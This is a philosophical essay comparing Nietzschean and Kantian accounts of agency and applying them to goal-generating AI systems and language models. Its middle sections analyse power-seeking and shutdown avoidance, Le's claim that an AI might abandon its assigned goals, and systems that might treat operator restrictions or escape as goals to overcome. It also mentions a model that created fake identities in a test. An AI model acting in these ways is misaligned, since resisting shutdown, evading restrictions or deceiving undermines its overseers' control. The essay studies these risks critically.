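Some difficult projects are seriously harmful. Huddleston imagines planning and committing a series of murders while evading detection for as long as possible. He makes this harder by choosing victims who are more likely to fight back and places with more bystanders. He denies that the challenge gives him any reason to do it. Katsafanas could answer that it gives him a weak reason, which his concern for other people's lives easily outweighs.

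Katsafanas may not have to concede even that much. He uses power as a standard for how people pursue the ends they already have. Huddleston doesn't want to kill anyone, so the aim of power gives him no reason to look for a more challenging way to do it.

This reply doesn't help with someone who *does* want to kill. Silk uses the example of JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo wholeheartedly shares the sadistic values of his father, a dictator. Katsafanas notes that most people value human life. JoJo doesn't, so he has no such value to weigh against power. Silk asks whether JoJo has most reason to seek and overcome resistance in murdering and oppressing people.

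Katsafanas could apply his rule that people must reject values that conflict with power, since cruelty is arguably such a value. A tyrant who wants defenseless victims is avoiding resistance, and if he crushes all opposition, he will have none left to overcome.

But on this argument, JoJo's only fault is that he makes things easy for himself. If he took on brave and well-armed opponents, his cruelty would pass the test. Huddleston's murderer already passes, because he prefers victims who struggle. Silk thinks that values like JoJo's are presumably compatible with willing power, even if power doesn't require them.

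The test could even reject the value most likely to stop JoJo. Suppose he begins to pity his victims. His pity gives him a reason to abandon a difficult campaign of terror, while power gives him a reason to continue. By Katsafanas's definition, pity is then the value that conflicts with power, and Katsafanas lists compassion among the values people may have to discard. If we count only frequent conflicts, as Silk suggests, the test might not reject pity, but it would not reject cruelty either.

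Katsafanas's other aim, agential activity, could rule out some versions of JoJo. Perhaps JoJo would stop approving of what he does if he learned that he only wanted to please his father. But if he learned this and was proud of it, he would satisfy the definition of agential activity.

JoJo is a problem for many theories, including any that base reasons on what people want. He is a more awkward problem for Katsafanas, because Katsafanas motivates constitutivism with the example of Allen, the sociopath who seems to have a reason to spare his uncle. The aim of power gives Allen no such reason, and may give him a reason to plan a more difficult murder.

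Judging goals by how interesting they are wouldn't exclude harmful ones either. The popularity of crime novels suggests that people find ingenious murders very interesting, and a language model trained on human writing might rate them the same way. Zhang and colleagues treat safety as a separate problem that researchers must solve before more powerful AI can bring great benefits.

### Three kinds of power

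JoJo's father has power in the ordinary sense, which includes control over people and resources. Huddleston distinguishes Katsafanas's kind of power, the overcoming of resistance, from two others. Someone's power as capacities consists of the features that enable her to achieve her goals. She has power as dominance, in his sense, when she correctly feels that she has achieved them.

Wanting to overcome resistance, wanting capacities and wanting dominance can conflict. Faced with a locked door, someone who wants to overcome resistance hopes for a lock she can only just pick. Someone who wants capacities would like to have the key, even if she never uses it, and someone who wants dominance would like to be inside already.

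The difference is greatest for an omnipotent being that could bring about anything by wishing for it. Nothing would resist such a being, so if power is overcoming resistance, the being would have no power. Huddleston takes this as a sign that the other two senses matter to our idea of power.

Among the measures that engineers use, learning progress is the closest to overcoming, although a marathon runner who has stopped improving shows how far apart they can be. The policy's reward for reaching a goal is closer to dominance. For capacities, researchers have a separate measure called empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define as

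empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action and S is what its sensors register afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what the agent will sense. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose a robot on a grid can step in four directions and sense where it is. In the open, the four steps lead to four different places, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the steps leave it where it was, so it can end up in only three places and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If someone locks it in a box where it can't move, its empowerment is zero.

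Empowerment measures what an agent *could* do, whether or not the agent does it. Salge and colleagues hope that it can unify drives as different as staying healthy, accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang, all of which give people more control over their surroundings. It also gives an agent something to prefer when there is nothing left to learn. In their experiments, simulated agents rebuilt a world of blocks to protect themselves from hazards and reach more of it.

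An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to remove obstacles, whereas an agent that seeks resistance needs to keep some. The omnipotent being would have as much empowerment as its sensors could register.

### Power as a means

In the literature on AI risk, "power-seeking" usually refers to capacities. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. The second claim is known as instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips still has reason to acquire money and electricity and to avoid being switched off.

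Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates several claims that discussions of this idea often conflate. Power would plausibly help most agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, because they may have other goals that count against doing so. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

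Some researchers have tried to support such claims with mathematics. In a 2021 paper that Thorstad examines, Alexander Turner and others define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward an agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight later rewards get. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is how well an agent can expect to do from a state onwards when its goals are uncertain.

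Turner and his co-authors proved that states with more options tend to have more power. They counted the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, and found that at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. A switched-off agent has only one option, so under most shuffles an agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering anyone. An agent that wants to be in a good position to achieve its goals may aim to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also doubts that shuffles are much use for understanding behaviour, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them.

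In one objection, he replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If one replies that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of options isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

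Thorstad is less convincing when he relies on the good sense of language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it answered no. But a sensible answer is limited evidence of how a system will behave. The model that Fourie describes, which created fake identities during a test, might well have answered that such conduct was wrong if someone had asked about it.

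In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks there is some truth to instrumental convergence. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take the first, since it can still do anything the second would have allowed.

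Real options usually open some possibilities and close others. Unless we know what a person wants, for example, we can't predict whether she will prefer a job in Oslo to one in Rome. Tarsney concludes that the theory may predict little in many situations, but that it is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This exception matters because people who fear an AI takeover have such agents in mind.

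An agent with the power aim might not behave like Tarsney's agent. A strong chess player who starts without her queen gives up many ways of winning and gains none. Tarsney's agent could never benefit from this, because it cares only about the final outcome, while the chess player also cares about how she wins.

### Le's argument that means become ends

In *What AI Wants*, Le agrees that every goal requires means such as intelligence, creativity and resources, which he takes to be what Nietzsche called power. He draws a more radical conclusion than Bostrom, arguing that because anything we could want requires power, we really want power itself. On this view, an advanced AI would recognise that the goal its makers gave it, such as producing paperclips, was only a means of becoming more powerful, and might abandon it.

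This is an argument against Bostrom, who thinks that an AI could go on pursuing any goal we gave it, and against Negarestani, who thinks that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals and norms without end. Le states it more confidently in the essay than in the thesis. In the essay, he writes that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would "surely" see its assigned goals this way, while in the thesis he only raises the possibility that an AI's more fundamental drives would override them.

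The fact that something is a means to every end is a weak reason to think it is itself a final end. Every driver needs fuel, but drivers don't want fuel more than they want to arrive. It is also unclear what would guide an agent that wanted only means, since a resource is useful only for achieving some further goal.

Means do sometimes become ends, as money does for a miser. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Later, in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI could perhaps come to pursue resources for their own sake in a similar way. But this would be an accident of its training, and Le needs the stronger claim that any intelligent system has such drives.

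Le and Katsafanas also mean different things by "power". For Katsafanas, the will to power is the form that the pursuit of other ends takes, so it couldn't replace those ends. A paperclip machine with Katsafanas's power aim would keep making paperclips, though perhaps by unnecessarily difficult methods.

### Restrictions as resistance

Operators restrict AI systems, for example by limiting their computing time or blocking their internet access. A system whose aim is to overcome resistance might seem likely to seek out these restrictions to defeat them.

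Katsafanas's theory suggests that it usually wouldn't, because he claims only that agents aim at resistance related to what they are doing. A system that works on mathematical proofs would aim at difficult proofs. A block on internet access wouldn't be the kind of resistance it aims at, just as a broken racket isn't for the squash player.

This is only partly reassuring. A player whose racket breaks finds another one, even though she doesn't enjoy the problem. The system might also try to get around the block simply because it was in the way, as a system with any other aim might. And if its job is to find security flaws, getting past barriers is the activity itself, and the barrier around the system may be the most challenging one available. Katsafanas's condition doesn't distinguish the barriers that the system's operators want it to attack from the ones they don't.

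Seeking resistance could also make a system more willing to accept limits. A golfer obeys the rule against carrying the ball because the game would be too easy without it. A system might likewise treat a limit on its computing time as part of what makes a proof worth attempting, and have little reason to seek extra computers that would make its problems easy. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because a system with more computers could look for harder proofs, just as a climber with better equipment may try a higher mountain.

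For the systems built so far, the range of possible goals probably matters more than the preference for difficulty. The robot arm can't practise escaping, because all its goals concern the positions of its gripper and two cubes. OMNI-EPIC's language model generates its own tasks, but only inside one physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues would like future versions to be able to write any code, including code that installs or changes other simulators.

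In a system like that, getting around a restriction could be one of the candidate goals. If the system sometimes failed at it and was improving, ranking goals by learning progress would put it above everything the system had already mastered. A check that goals are interesting might not remove it either, since escaping a restriction isn't a minor variation on a familiar task such as collecting wood.

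## Self-legislation and overcoming resistance compared

An agent that ranks its goals by learning progress cannot reject learning progress as a basis for ranking them. Kantians think that the ability to reject such a basis, more than the pursuit of any particular goal, is what makes someone an agent. Korsgaard, who has developed this view most fully, is a constitutivist like Katsafanas, but she denies that the standards of action could come from an aim we happen to have.

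### Korsgaard's argument

Katsafanas outlines the argument. With the step about reflection included, it runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is an action only if it belongs to the agent as a whole.
2. A self-conscious agent stands back from her motives, so she needs a principle for choosing between them.
3. Her behaviour belongs to her as a whole if and only if her principle unifies her.
4. Only the categorical imperative fully unifies an agent.
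5. So the categorical imperative is the constitutive principle of action.

The idea that an action belongs to the whole agent goes back to Plato, who compared a person to a city. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett, 2011) gives a modern version of the comparison. When Canada's foreign minister demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, Canada makes the demand, because its constitution gives the minister authority to speak for it. A Canadian commentator who demands the same thing speaks only for himself. Similarly, Korsgaard thinks that if a desire moves someone without the assent of her reason, something has happened inside her but she hasn't acted.

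People need a principle of choice because they can consider a desire without acting on it. Someone who wants both to go for a walk and to carry on working has to decide between the two. Her principle might be to follow the stronger desire or to do whatever is honourable.

The categorical imperative is Kant's basic principle of morality, which tells us to act only on maxims that we can will as universal laws. A maxim is a plan together with its purpose, such as exercising to be healthy. Suppose someone plans to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. If everybody who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would fail, so she can't consistently will it as a law for everyone. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, describes a further test for maxims that everyone could follow without contradiction. They pass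 only if we could rationally want to live in a world where everyone followed them.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, explains how Kant arrives at this principle. Most rules depend on a condition. "You ought to exercise" applies to people who have made health their end, and a rule based on God's commands applies only to people who are bound to obey God. A rule for all rational beings can't depend on any such condition, so Kant argues that it can require only that our maxims have the form of a law.

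### How much unity an action needs

Garnett objects that "unity" has several senses. The members of a terrorist organisation may agree completely on ideology while being scattered around the world, and republican constitutions deliberately divide power and are no worse for it. Likewise, a divided person might still be an agent, though a flawed one, as a clumsy person is. A Kantian can reply that some unity is necessary, since otherwise nothing would distinguish what I do from what happens in me. That seems right, but even a bad constitution can give the foreign minister the authority to speak for Canada.

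The need for a principle of choice is also open to doubt. Garnett borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption. She then can't bring herself to sign the papers, though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She acts on her desire to keep this child, without any view about what other mothers should do. Korsgaard argues that a person with no principle to identify with could only watch her desires conflict. But this mother identifies with her love for the child, so she isn't just a spectator.

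A Kantian might say that the mother should step back from her love and ask whether to act on it. Garnett answers that the mother could equally step back from a principle, and then from whatever principle she used to judge that one. Korsgaard holds that this regress stops at principles that make rational choice possible. Garnett allows that this may be true, but Korsgaard can't rely on it here, because the argument is supposed to prove it.

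Korsgaard argues that only the categorical imperative fully unifies an agent, and she supports this by describing people with other principles. Jeremy, a student, always acts on his strongest desire. He sits down to revise for an exam but goes out for some air, stops at a bookshop, meets a friend who takes him to a bar, and goes home with a headache from the noise and nothing done. Garnett points out that Jeremy followed his principle all evening. A tyrant who pursues power with total determination looks more unified than most decent people, yet Korsgaard ranks him below Jeremy. She replies that a just person can keep to her principles whatever happens, while everyone else would lose their unity in some circumstances. But a person devoted to honour can also do the honourable thing whatever happens.

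Korsgaard needs a further step to get from universal maxims to morality. If you and I want the same object, I can admit that my reason for shooting you gives you an equally good reason for shooting me, and still try to shoot you first. She therefore argues that reasons must be public, meaning that they have force for everyone, and that people who treat their reasons as private are divided even within themselves. Her example is Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will inherit an estate and expects to have become more conservative by then. He signs a contract now that will give the land to the peasants, which she sees as an act of war against his future self. Garnett replies that a thoroughly virtuous person who foresaw her own moral decline might do much the same.

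Katsafanas objects that partly unified agents still act. Suppose unity runs from 0 to 100, behaviour counts as action from 20 upwards, and a person can reach 100 only by following the categorical imperative. Acting then commits a person to reaching 20, but doesn't by itself commit them to going further. If Korsgaard raised the threshold to 100, nobody could act immorally, because immoral behaviour wouldn't be action.

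Korsgaard replies by comparing agents to houses. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one by a standard that applies to it because it is a house. Similarly, people who act immorally do act, but they do it badly. This comparison explains how bad action is possible. However, someone who doesn't need a house can reasonably build a shed, and the comparison doesn't explain why someone who is content with partial unity should want more.

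Pauer-Studer thinks the reply also conflicts with the rest of Korsgaard's theory. To explain bad action, Korsgaard says that a person can govern herself by the wrong law, such as a principle of honour or of prudence. To justify morality, she says that a will that gives itself a law must adopt the categorical imperative. Pauer-Studer's solution is to make the categorical imperative constitutive of moral practice, not of agency as such. A chess player who moves a pawn sideways once has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, her opponent will conclude that she has stopped playing. In the same way, someone who rejected morality altogether would no longer be a moral agent, though she would still be an agent. This avoids the conflict but gives up Korsgaard's most ambitious claim, since a person could now ask why she should take part in moral practice.

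### Choosing goals and choosing laws

Korsgaard holds that rational beings choose their actions, their ends, and the laws that govern these choices. The robot arm that practises pushing instead of stacking has, loosely speaking, chosen an end, but the law governing that choice is the sampler's formula, which engineers wrote. Generating more goals does not change this. Absolute Zero can invent new problems indefinitely, but it did not choose the rule that favours problems its solver finds hard.

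Hyperagents, the self-rewriting programs, are a harder case because they can change a rule that governs their later changes. A Kantian would ask why the new rule survived. It survived largely because versions using it did well on tasks the researchers had set. For Korsgaard, governing oneself means following principles that one regards as the laws that should govern one's conduct. A program can replace one rule with another without regarding either as a law that should govern what it does.

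Kantians make a similar complaint about human aims. Kant called it "heteronomy" when a will takes its law from something other than itself. He thought that inclinations are just personal tastes, from which we learn nothing about their objects. According to Korsgaard, he first held that the laws of nature simply drive people who act on inclination, but later held that these people act on a principle of self-love. On this later view, a principle that puts self-love above morality can't be fully their own, so their choice of it must be partly the effect of outside influences.

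Making an aim inescapable doesn't help, because a person who can't give up an aim has even less claim to have chosen it. On Katsafanas's account, we have the power aim because of how we happened to evolve, and we may not know that we have it. Korsgaard argues that we have reason to take the means to an end only if we *will* it, not merely want it. Nobody wills an end she is unaware of. If Korsgaard is right, an unconscious aim gives no reasons, and Katsafanas can't apply his Success principle to the power aim of anyone who is unaware of it.

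Katsafanas could answer that a will is hard to recognise as anyone's if all its aims lie outside it. If drives shape everything I notice and care about, it is odd to treat them as something external to me. He does accept a drawback of relying on aims, which is that the reasons he derives are universal but not necessarily categorical. A categorical reason would apply to a person whatever her motives were. Kant wanted moral requirements to be categorical, and someone who shares that ambition will find the power aim too weak even if it exists.

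### Whether reflection frees us from motives

Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, divides the Kantian account of choice into three claims:

- **Suspension:** when a person reflects on her motives, she suspends their influence.
- **Inclination:** motives incline her without settling what she does, so she could have the same motives and choose differently.
- **Choice:** when she chooses between two things she could do, she typically does what she has chosen.

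He argues that Nietzsche, in his later works, accepts modest versions of Inclination and Choice but rejects Suspension. For example, a man reflecting on his jealousy remembers that Sarah came home a little late and ended a phone call rather quickly. These facts strike him as good grounds for suspicion *because* he is jealous. He believes he is examining his jealousy from a distance, but it still affects what he notices and how much weight he gives to what he notices, so reflecting on it does not suspend its influence.

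Katsafanas describes two models of how the will works. On the triggering model, which he attributes to Kantians, a desire can't move a reflective person until she consents to it. A man tempted by ice cream decides that it isn't worth the calories and doesn't eat it. On the vector model, which he attributes to Nietzsche, a decision adds one more motive to those already present. An alcoholic resolves not to drink, holds out for a while and then drinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his craving has a strength of 6 and his motives against drinking total 4. A resolution worth 1 raises that total to only 5, so he drinks. If the two sides had been equal before he made the resolution, it would have been enough to stop him.

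On the vector model, conscious thought still has effects, though usually slow ones. When a man loses his religion and stops believing that sex is sinful, the shame that accompanied his sexual urges gradually fades. Nietzsche therefore distinguishes strong wills from weak ones, rather than free from unfree ones.

The jealous man is a serious problem for Suspension, the view that reflection stops motives from influencing choice. Korsgaard can avoid the problem by making her claim about how people must think of themselves when they decide. She imagines a woman who knows that a device in her brain is determining her every thought today. The woman decides to work, realises that the device must have caused the decision, rebelliously decides to go shopping, and realises that it must have caused that too. This knowledge can't help her choose. To do anything, she has to ignore the device and decide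 as if she were free. The jealous man also has to decide as if he were free, even though his jealousy is misleading him. Katsafanas leaves open whether Kant's moral theory could survive without Suspension.

Katsafanas also keeps a Kantian element in his own theory, since he requires agential activity of reflective agents. But while Korsgaard asks whether a person could will her maxim as a law for everyone, Katsafanas asks whether she would still approve of her action if she learned her motives for it.

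### Two readings of the same systems

The Nietzschean reading of autotelic AI has the advantage of describing something engineers have built. A goal sampler is a lasting preference that leads the system to pursue one goal after another, and anyone can inspect its formula. The reading doesn't require the system to have language, consciousness or a conception of itself. The Kantian reading has the advantage of explaining why so many people feel that these systems lack something human agents have, however many goals they generate. On this reading, the systems lack the ability to question the basis on which they choose.

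| | Overcoming resistance | Self-legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with how the systems work | Partial, because samplers favour progress or difficulty but policies don't | Poor for the robot arm, uncertain for language models |
| Simple learners and animals | Agents if they seek resistance | Not agents in the full sense |
| Acting badly | Overcoming less resistance than one could | Acting on a principle that unifies one poorly |
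| Whether the norm binds | Only if the system's aims give it reasons | Only if the system can regard a principle as its own |
| Evidence against | The system acts just as well without the preference | The principles it states don't affect what it does |

The Nietzschean reading may count more animals as agents than Korsgaard's view does, depending on what the animals want. Katsafanas mentions a bird that sees food but holds back when it notices a cat. He says that one of the bird's desires is simply stronger than another, and that this doesn't take a strong will. Korsgaard, as Garnett presents her, thinks that instincts cause animals to act and that only people choose which desires to follow, so on her view the bird doesn't act in the full sense. But the bird doesn't seem to want resistance either, since it would presumably be happier with the food and no cat. Katsafanas could say that his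 argument concerns only human actions, but then it wouldn't apply to the bird or the robot arm.

Each reading explains a kind of failure that the other misses. Suppose the arm wastes an afternoon on an unlearnable task because chance makes its results look like progress. The arm has done badly by a standard built into its own sampler. A Kantian can't say this, because the arm never adopted a principle that it could fall short of. The Nietzschean reading misses the failure of JoJo, the dictator's cruel son, whereas a Kantian can say that his maxims fail the test of universal law.

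It is less clear that either norm would *bind* a machine. Katsafanas's Success principle covers anything that aims at a goal. The arm's sampler aims at learning progress in the loose sense that it corrects its course towards it, but a thermostat aims at keeping a room at 20 degrees in the same sense. If Success applies to both, the thermostat has a normative reason to turn on the heating, which hardly anyone would accept. Katsafanas could limit the principle to intentional activity, but he would then have to show that the sampler's choices are intentional. On Korsgaard's view, a principle binds only beings that can take it as a guide to what they should do, so she avoids this difficulty, but her norm doesn't apply to the arm at all.

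The Kantian reading is also harder to test than the Nietzschean one, which researchers can check by removing a system's preference for difficulty. Korsgaard accepts Kant's view that nobody can observe rational activity, even their own. When we look inward, we find one thought following another, but we can't tell whether reasoning produced the sequence. An experiment could therefore show that a machine's principles have no effect on its behaviour, but not that the machine governs itself.

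### Language models and their own motives

Unlike the arm, language models can state a principle, criticise it and replace it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system exercises rational autonomy if it has ends it can articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds. People don't choose their starting point, so the objection that a model's makers trained it to have its ends has a parallel in the human case. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports the philosopher Jeff Sebo's warning against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape them.

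Korsgaard's example of the device in the brain supports this reply, although she doesn't apply it to machines. The woman in her example still has to decide what to do, even though the device determines everything she thinks. Programming alone therefore can't rule out agency. A model's agency depends on whether it ever faces a decision as she does or only produces the kind of sentences she would.

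Katsafanas's demand for stable approval doesn't require reliable introspection. His definition concerns what *would* happen to someone's approval if she learned more about her motives, so another person can supply the information. Suppose researchers train one copy of a model to prefer hard problems and another to prefer easy ones. They have each copy choose some problems and ask whether it approves of its choices. They then show it the record of its training and ask again. A copy that withdraws its approval fails the test, like the woman who stays at home out of an anxiety she hasn't recognised.

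If both copies keep their approval, they pass the test, but the result could mean very little, because a model trained to defend its answers might approve of anything. Robertson's example of a man brought up to obey raises the same difficulty about people. The researchers could add a copy with a motive that it ought to reject on reflection, such as a trained preference for problems that advertise a company's products. If that copy objects to its motive and the others don't, approval at least depends on which motive a copy has learned.

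Self-knowledge matters more on the Kantian view, because it is hard to stand back from a motive without knowing what it is. Researchers could ask each copy which kind of problem it prefers before showing it the record. A correct answer wouldn't be enough to show self-knowledge, since the copy might have inferred it from its own past choices, as an observer could. Researchers would have to compare its answers with those of another model that had seen the same choices. Even then, we couldn't deny the model agency because of a poor result without also denying it to the jealous man, who is wrong about what is moving him.

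The agent that cancelled its own juggling record, on one of Cloos and colleagues' simulated islands, can be read as wanting more resistance or as holding itself to a rule. If a record were honest but easy, an agent that wants resistance should be dissatisfied with it, whereas an agent that cares about keeping its rule should let it stand. Even if the agent was keeping a rule, it would have given itself a rule for a game, like a golfer who refuses to count a putt she nudged. It need not think that anybody in its position should follow the rule, which is what Kantians mean by a law.

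### A thinner account of agency

We may not need either reading to describe what a robot does, and so may not need to find a hidden aim in its every movement or decide whether it has a will. Sebo distinguishes minimal, intentional and rational agency. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals and adapting to one's surroundings. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to assess one's beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. On this scheme, the arm is a minimal agent, and so is the version that picks its tasks at random. Birds easily qualify as minimal agents too.

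Other speakers at the symposium were more reluctant to call such systems agents. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agents in the philosophical sense pursue their own ends, while people assign AI systems theirs. The arm falls in between, since it selects its goals from a range that engineers fixed. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, suggested treating such features as matters of degree. Fourie describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that would do this by rating each system's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The arm would score low on generality and the island agents much higher, and no line would separate agents from everything else.

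A thin account can even supply a norm. Katsafanas notes that the least ambitious kind of constitutivism claims only that anyone who acts should take the necessary means to their ends. Korsgaard agrees that this requirement comes from the nature of action, though she thinks the categorical imperative does too. A similar means-end requirement applies to the arm, which has pushed badly if it knocks the cube off the table. This requirement applies whether the sampler picked the task for its learning progress or at random, and it doesn't imply that the arm should have looked for a more difficult way to push.

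The thin account has no standard for judging ends. It gives no grounds for criticizing JoJo, and no help to a person who wonders whether her work has become too easy. That is a serious gap in a theory of how people should live, and both Korsgaard and Katsafanas are trying to fill it. The robot arm can't wonder about its ends, so a description of it doesn't need such a standard, and for systems like that the thin account is the best of the three.

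The description "it pursued a goal" is less satisfactory for the agent that threw out its juggling record, because it leaves out the most interesting part of what happened. If some language models do assess and revise their own standards, the relevant category is rational agency, about which both philosophers have more to say. Katsafanas's condition is easier to test, but a system could meet it by approving of everything it does. Korsgaard's is harder to meet that way, since a maxim can fail her test however firmly the agent approves of it. But the mother in Frankfurt's example acts without meeting Korsgaard's condition, so failing to meet it wouldn't show that a machine isn't an agent.
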